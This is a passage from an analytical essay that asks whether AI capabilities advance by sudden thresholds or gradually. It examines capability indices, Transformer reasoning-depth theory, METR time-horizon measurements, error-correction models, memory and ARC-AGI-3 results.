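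Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, at a smaller model size. Below a minimum size (three layers in one set of experiments), no model could handle the longer numbers. At that size, some very successful runs appeared abruptly, but most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger. A chart of single runs can therefore show a real threshold but place it far from the model size where it occurs.

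They saw something similar in a real language model. Instead of training one from scratch, they reset the final layer of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and retrained it from 80 seeds on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most runs scored near zero because they did not learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more, which is the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The two groups also appeared under a continuous metric. However, they differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, so the result is little evidence about jumps in reasoning.

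Nobody can afford this check for the largest models. A developer trains a leading model once, so outsiders have only that single run to interpret.

### Plotting against training loss

A model's size is a rough guide to how much it has learned, since a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on little. Training loss is a more direct measure. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

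Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. For the two exams, the threshold stayed the same when the researchers used continuous metrics.

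This is good evidence for a threshold in loss rather than size. It also explains why a jump can seem to depend on size when the amount of training is fixed, since a larger model then reaches a lower loss. In the scaling formula that Du and colleagues use, a model with N parameters has a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. A threshold in loss therefore corresponds to one size, but that size changes if the developer changes the amount of data.

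At a loss of 2.2, the scores started to climb gradually rather than leap. The number has no special meaning and does not apply to a model trained on different data, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The last check is whether a jump shows up across many tests. The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). The table shows some of the models that set records on the ECI, using Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. Two models serve as the scale's fixed points, so they have no interval.

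| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed point |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed point |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

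There are two claims to check, a change of pace and a step. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The later figure is fairly secure, since Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave it as 15.5 in December 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18.

The earlier figure, an average of 8 points a year, is much less reliable. The record rose by only 1.4 points in the nearly 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so much of that average must come from faster gains before GPT-4, and the estimates for those gains are shaky. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6, with an interval of 104 to 122. Epoch advises caution about anything before 2023.

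The step came with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, the record rose by 6.6 points in 12 weeks. It would have risen by 1.8 points at the old trend of 8 points a year, and by 3.5 at the new trend of 15. The bottom of o1-mini's interval is 3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rise was clearly faster than the old trend but not necessarily faster than the new one. By December the evidence for a jump was stronger, because the record had risen by 12.7 points in six months. The new trend would have given a rise of 7.4 points, and even the bottom of o1's interval is above that.

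Nobody can retrain o1 from other seeds, but results from other developers' reasoning models are a partial substitute. In Epoch's figures, DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model released a month earlier. The reasoning and ordinary versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 are 5.7 points apart. The intervals do not overlap in either pair. The January 2025 reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only about 1 point above the ordinary version from December 2024, with wide intervals, so the method may not have produced the same jump everywhere.

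Much of the pattern also remains when the metric changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

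That fits the idea of a barrier falling, but reasoning may not explain the whole change. The best non-reasoning score rose by 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, after barely moving in the previous year. Progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up as well, and a single line at 6 points a year averages the slower and faster periods together.

Another difficulty is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in capability. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The distance between points on the ECI depends on the modelling assumptions. This matters most when comparing rates from different years, at different parts of the scale, and less for a step between two models released a few months apart.

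Since the step, the record has risen at a steady rate, 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If each advance had been bringing the next one sooner, the second rate would probably have been higher. But given the interval for Claude Fable 5, the second rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 19, so a moderate acceleration could have gone undetected.

A single new model is rarely enough to show whether a jump is real. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model appeared to represent six months of progress in about two on the company's own version of the index. Outsiders who converted the result to Epoch's scale estimated that the model was roughly on trend. Todd thought the apparent lead was most likely due to chance or to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

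## Reasoning depth and planning horizon

The ECI combines many abilities, so it cannot show which of them has a threshold. Reasoning depth is the number of steps a system can take in a row when each step depends on the result of the previous one. It is a good ability to examine on its own because researchers have proved that it has a limit.

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer does one round of calculation on all the input tokens at once and passes its results up, and the top layer produces the next token. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 rounds in sequence before it produces its first token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. A longer question requires more calculation, but the model does the extra work in parallel.

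Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer. Suppose someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps two at a time. A person who wants to know where each cup ended up follows the swaps one by one, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps.

### What written steps add

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a Transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working side by side could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical. The limit comes from the parallel computation that made Transformers successful by letting developers train them at enormous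 scale. Any other design that is equally parallel would probably have a similar limit.

The cup problem almost certainly lies outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list other such problems, such as whether you can get from one place to another on a network of one-way roads. This isn't certain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, though complexity theorists generally assume it is.

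Merrill and Sabharwal then studied models that write intermediate tokens before answering, a method called chain of thought. Each token becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so the model can store a result in it and continue from there. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 rounds of computation in sequence. How much this helps depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length, n.

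| Written steps | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a suitable Transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more, and still not the road problem |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | The road problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

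Merrill and Sabharwal add that the last row is likely impractical because running a large model that many times would cost too much.

This is a threshold in the strict sense. A suitable Transformer can track the cups through lists of every length if it writes one step per swap, but no Transformer can do so without written steps. The barrier is also clear, since without those steps the model cannot feed its results back into its own calculation.

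Writing out the steps seems to help partly for this mechanical reason. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites experiments in which models did better when they were only told to think step by step, and even when the worked examples in the prompt contained incorrect reasoning.

### What the theorems leave open

The proofs concern inputs of unlimited length. No fixed number of layers is enough for every list of swaps, but a fixed number may be enough for any list people actually write. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and doubling the list adds one more round. A model with 100 layers might therefore have plenty of depth for the cup problem and still fail because it never learned this method in training.

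The positive results have a similar gap. They show that a somewhat idealised Transformer could solve the problem with the right parameters, but not that training will find those parameters or that a trained model will get each written step right.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of an OpenAI model from September 2026 that had to answer without written reasoning. Its 50 per cent time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the tests were nearly too easy to give a confident figure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did much better on tasks that need serial reasoning, including ones that require following a chain of references. The theoretical limit still applied, so the model must have been using its available depth better.

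The timing is also evidence against the idea that capabilities jump as soon as a barrier is removed. Merrill and Sabharwal trace written intermediate steps to papers from 2021 and 2022, but the ECI record barely rose in the year after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Models could write out their reasoning by then, but they weren't good enough at it for long reasoning to help much.

### Reinforcement learning and the first reasoning models

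A language model that has only learned to predict text has little practice at working through a problem for thousands of tokens. If it makes a mistake early, it tends to continue as if the mistake were correct. Reinforcement learning gives it that practice. Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to supply the reasoning. The model can also learn to check its work and backtrack, because attempts that include these steps succeed more often.

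OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. Better text prediction does not seem to explain the improvement that followed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, examines figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predicted text before any further training. The figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from further training and the move to reasoning models. The figures may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

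The ECI gives fairly good evidence of a jump at o1, but time horizons are more ambiguous. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which came 21 months later. At METR's old estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 32 minutes by then, so o1 was only slightly ahead of the old trend. There could still have been a jump, because a long stall followed by a sudden rise would give the same two points.

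Even the tenfold increase may exaggerate the change in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the difference between the time horizons of GPT-4 and o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

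*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about tenfold a year after o1, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth would slow because reinforcement learning began with a tiny share of the compute budget, and that share can't keep doubling. Five doublings raise it from 1 per cent to 32 per cent, which leaves room for fewer than two more. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

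Reasoning depth has thus shown both patterns. The limit on what a model can solve by answering at once is a true threshold, but removing it had no dramatic effect by itself. Reinforcement learning then brought a moderate jump, followed by faster progress that may not last.

### A simple model of long tasks

Planning horizon is the length of task that a system can carry through to the end. The simplest model of it is the one behind the 30-step example, in which the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy on each step. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the 50 per cent horizon:

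n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.99 this is 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 it is 693. When errors are rare, the formula is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies this kind of long execution by testing ordinary and reasoning models on a long artificial task. The formula takes the steps as given, so it leaves out the part of planning that involves choosing them.

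Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's data. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the system's half-life. The system has a 25 per cent chance of completing a task twice that long and a 12.5 per cent chance of completing one three times as long.

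### Catching errors

People who finish long projects make many mistakes along the way and correct most of them. Suppose a system makes an error on a share e of its steps and catches and repairs a share c of those errors. The errors that survive occur at a rate of e(1 − c) per step, so the horizon becomes:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − c)) ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − c))

| Share of errors caught | 50% horizon if 1% of steps go wrong | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
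|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 steps | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |
| 99.9% | 69,314 steps | 99% |

As c approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit, even though the system makes mistakes just as often. For a 1,000-step project, the system would be unreliable when c is 90 per cent and dependable when c is 99 per cent.

The model overestimates horizons for work in which mistakes are hard to notice or undo. If 5 per cent of errors are beyond repair, for example because the system has deleted the only copy of a file, the horizon cannot exceed about 1,400 steps, however well the system handles the rest. METR's tasks are fairly forgiving of mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Horizons on those tasks may therefore be longer than on work where a single mistake cannot be undone.

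Repairs can also cause new errors. If each repair introduces m new errors on average, and the system repairs those too, clearing up one original mistake takes an average of 1/(1 − m) repairs. That is 2 repairs when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At m = 1 or above, the expected number of repairs is infinite. This would be a threshold of the same kind as the critical point in Yudkowsky's uranium pile. It could matter in practice because METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The published horizons do not show how close current systems are to this threshold.

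### Where the simple model fails

If the error rate is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's results on its original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
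| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The model fits Claude Opus 4.5 very badly. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon more than tripled, but the 80 per cent horizon rose by only about a third. METR finds similar trends at both levels over the whole series, so the divergence across these three models may not continue. Still, a user who needs reliable work would have noticed much less progress than the 50 per cent horizon suggests.

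One explanation is that errors become rarer as a task goes on, perhaps because the riskiest part is understanding the problem and setting up the tools. Statisticians often describe this with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of lasting until time t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale and a κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Under this curve the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/κ), so Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord has since given up the constant half-life and now thinks the risk declines during a task.

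But *Within-task hazards* points out that the success curve alone cannot show that the risk falls during a task, because the same curve would appear if the risk were constant within each task but differed between tasks. If a system has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, each group has the predicted ratio of 0.32. For the two groups combined, however, the 80 per cent horizon is about 20 minutes and the 50 per cent horizon is about 97 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.21. The ratio is lower because the short tasks include many that the system finds hard, while most of its successes on long tasks come from the group it finds easy.

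METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had the constant half-life implied by its time horizon, only about 3 to 7 per cent of tasks in this range should have had all successes or all failures. Differences between tasks therefore explain a lot of this pattern, though the risk of failure may also fall as a task goes on.

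In the simple model, a system reaches a longer horizon by making fewer slips. GPT-5's results suggest that it also lacked something that particular tasks required, since trying again did not help. That is closer to the idea of barriers, but a third of the tasks in a varied collection probably involves many small missing skills, and the horizon would rise smoothly as training added them one by one.

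### METR's measurements

METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI system's success rate against task length and reads off where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Lee gives these rounded results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
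| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.6, 7 or 17 hours in a year.

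Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the original set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper for the same models. Fithian's easy stretch may also have inflated the rate since 2024, because leading models were still passing through it that year.

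The trend is nevertheless more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, including in failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, but that error would multiply every horizon by the same amount and so would not change the doubling time. It would distort the trend only if it varied with task length, for example if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

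In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains the shape of the fitted curve. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent, and reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from about 14.5 hours to 12. Modelling choices like this matter most for the strongest models, which fail so few tasks that the data barely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Their estimated horizons therefore depend more on the assumptions behind the curve.

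That is also why METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set, only 31 take people 8 hours or more. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon is taken as exactly 3 hours, the doubling time between the two models could be between about six weeks and eight months. METR added its warning in May 2026, along with a result for Claude Mythos Preview, so we cannot tell from the horizon series whether progress has sped up since then.

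### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of METR's evaluations of public models from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

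*Research acceleration* uses OpenAI's records to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take 3 and 6 hours, and the error rate is constant throughout a task, the 50 per cent horizon rose from 1.4 to 2.7 hours based on the shorter tasks, and from 2.0 to 4.0 hours based on the longer ones. Either way, it roughly doubled in seven months. That is close to METR's estimate of the long-run rate and much slower than its estimate for the period since 2024, though the kinds of task that researchers give agents may have changed over those seven months.

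In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the overstatement. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a system can do 8 hours of an experienced employee's job. The widening is less certain, because his comparison at 80 per cent reliability covers only June to October.

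None of these sources shows a sudden leap in planning horizon. It has grown gradually, though this can look like a threshold to users because a steady fall in uncorrected errors eventually makes a long project worth handing over. Reasoning and planning also seem to share a cause. A model that reasons at length can notice its own mistakes, which lets it finish longer tasks, and horizons began to grow faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Treating deep reasoning and long planning as separate barriers may therefore mean counting much of the same progress twice.

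## Memory and abstraction

A language model can hold a memory in its context, in storage that its harness manages, or in its weights (parameters). The context is all the text the model is working from, including instructions, documents and its own reasoning so far. The model can use all of this text at once, but space is limited and the contents are lost when the session ends. Notes that the harness saves last longer, but the model can use them only when the harness puts them back into the context. Storing a memory in the weights requires further training, but the model can then use it without looking it up.

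Continual learning, in the strict sense, means changing a model's weights while it is in use. Developers normally freeze the weights before release. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, compares such a model to an employee who is always in the first hour of a new job. Some writers use the term more loosely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* applies it to carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next, which a model can do with notes alone.

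### Continual learning as the missing piece

Continual learning is a natural candidate for the last missing capability, because a system that kept learning could work on its own weaknesses. If it planned badly in a particular job, it would learn to plan better over months of doing that job. Crossing this one threshold would then improve several other abilities without a separate discovery for each.

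Others share Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion about memory. According to *35 Thoughts*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten components of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. To test storage, an examiner might ask the model to summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw the day before. The table shows six of the ten components.

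| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for all ten** | **27** | **57** |

If the points are added, perfect storage would have raised GPT-5's score from 57 to 67. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with geometric means, which multiply the scores so that strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 scores 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the geometric mean is only 1.9, even after a tiny number replaces the zero. If abilities combine like this, supplying the missing one would sharply improve the whole system. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects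 to the equal weighting for a similar reason and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent.

The change between the two models is better evidence than a formula, which is only an assumption about how abilities combine. The total score rose by 30 points and reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while long-term storage stayed at 0. The lack of storage did not stop other abilities from improving, though it may have limited what people could do with them.

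### Longer contexts and better notes

The opposing view is that memory needs no breakthrough because longer contexts and better notes will gradually be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. They argue that long contexts will not be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks, and that they require a lot of computation. A standard Transformer does compare each token with every earlier one, so ten times the context means about a hundred times as many comparisons.

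*35 Thoughts* shares these doubts and adds two more. A programmer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest of it better, and giving each part to a separate agent and then discarding the agent's memory loses that understanding. The essay also questions whether models can learn a new idea from examples in their context, because models that could do so would be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. Models now solve most of those puzzles, so this objection is much weaker than it was.

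Harness memory has also kept improving. AVO, an agent built by the chip maker NVIDIA, worked on one programming problem for seven days, using stored results and reasoning to resume where it had left off. NVIDIA reports that the memory system in NOOA, another of its agents, scored 11.8 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than notes kept in ordinary files. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives each note a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has repeatedly confirmed, so that bad guesses are less likely to influence later decisions. None of this required a new kind of model. But NVIDIA's figures are self-reported, and working for a week on a problem where a program can test each attempt falls far short of learning a profession.

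Continual learning may come by degrees too. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, far more than any job supplies, so a model learning on the job would have to learn from much less data. After a month-long project, it might find out only whether the project succeeded. *35 Thoughts* also expresses doubt that developers could merge a copy that had learned accountancy with one that had learned therapy, and notes that the accountancy copy's weights would contain details about its clients.

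Test-time training is already a limited form of learning during use. A program adjusts a model's weights using the examples in a puzzle before the model answers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the three best entries in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition advanced this method and ways of combining several models, and the winner scored 24.03 per cent. Learning from one puzzle is much easier than accumulating a year's experience, but it shows that models can learn during use to varying degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might consist of a small add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting.

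The leading products of 2026 still seem to store memories mainly as text. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the company runs its models in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model's private reasoning stays in the conversation history, and when the history gets too long, a summary replaces it. OpenAI calls this compaction, and it does not change the model's weights. Developers may have gone further in private, but given the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 described below, it is unclear how much continual learning would add.

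### What ARC-AGI tasks require

Abstraction is the ability to find the general rule behind particular cases. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced a test of it, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, judges AI systems by how close they come to human efficiency.

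*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but made the puzzles harder. According to The Decoder, they require solvers to interpret symbols, combine several rules and apply a rule differently depending on context. People averaged 60 per cent, and a panel of experts solved every puzzle for about $17 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to see what they do, work out the goal and use what it learns on later levels. The score combines the number of levels completed with the number of actions taken, relative to a human baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public ones, because the score penalises wasted moves. The games require memory and planning as well as abstract reasoning, though ARC Prize has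 described them as isolating abstract reasoning.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 solved about 4 per cent of the puzzles when the test came out in March 2025, and eWeek lists 1.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and zero for Claude 3.7. The best score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and 84.6 per cent in February 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4 per cent for that model by July 2026.

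ARC-AGI-3 followed a similar course in less than six months. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Result | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a revised version of ARC Prize's paper. ARC Prize (2026) originally announced 0.26 per cent.

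Astra continued a very fast rise in the record score when scores are converted to odds, s/(1 − s), where s is the score. The odds doubled about every 19 days from March to July and about every 21 days from July to September. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", and the record did rise by 32.5 percentage points in six weeks, but percentage points are a poor scale for a score that starts near zero and cannot pass 100 per cent. The odds trend is based on only three results, and the score is not a simple pass rate.

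Progress within a single game looks more like a threshold. ARC Prize found that once a leading model "understands" how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. A model reaches this point in different games at different stages of its development, so its average performance across all games can rise smoothly.

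### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also includes a second set of scores for the same model on the same unpublished games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at each reasoning level.

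| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The higher scores did not come from using more tokens. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so this is better evidence than a company's report on its own harness.

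More reasoning mostly helped in the standard harness, apart from the odd result at the lowest settings, and made almost no difference in the other harness. This is likely because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again before each move, which extra reasoning helps it do, while a model that keeps its earlier conclusions needs less new reasoning, so memory and reasoning depth were partly substitutes in this test.

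The results with reasoning switched off complicate that explanation. The score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, even though there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. A better record of the game itself may account for much of the gain, but ARC Prize changed both features together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some reports exaggerated Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing scores of 99.9 per cent and 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol.

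### Abstraction, memory or engineering

Earlier in 2026, poor abstraction seemed to be the obvious problem. ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but did not turn this into a rule. In one game, Opus identified that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. The models also misidentified unfamiliar games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and sometimes beat a level without identifying why their actions had worked.

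OpenAI later gave a different explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness ARC Prize then used deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its original score suggested, but Astra's results support its point about memory.

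Lost memory might explain why GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect in one game and then kept returning to other theories, but it cannot explain every failure. Opus won a level of another game while misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the next level while holding to the same misunderstanding, which a better memory would have preserved.

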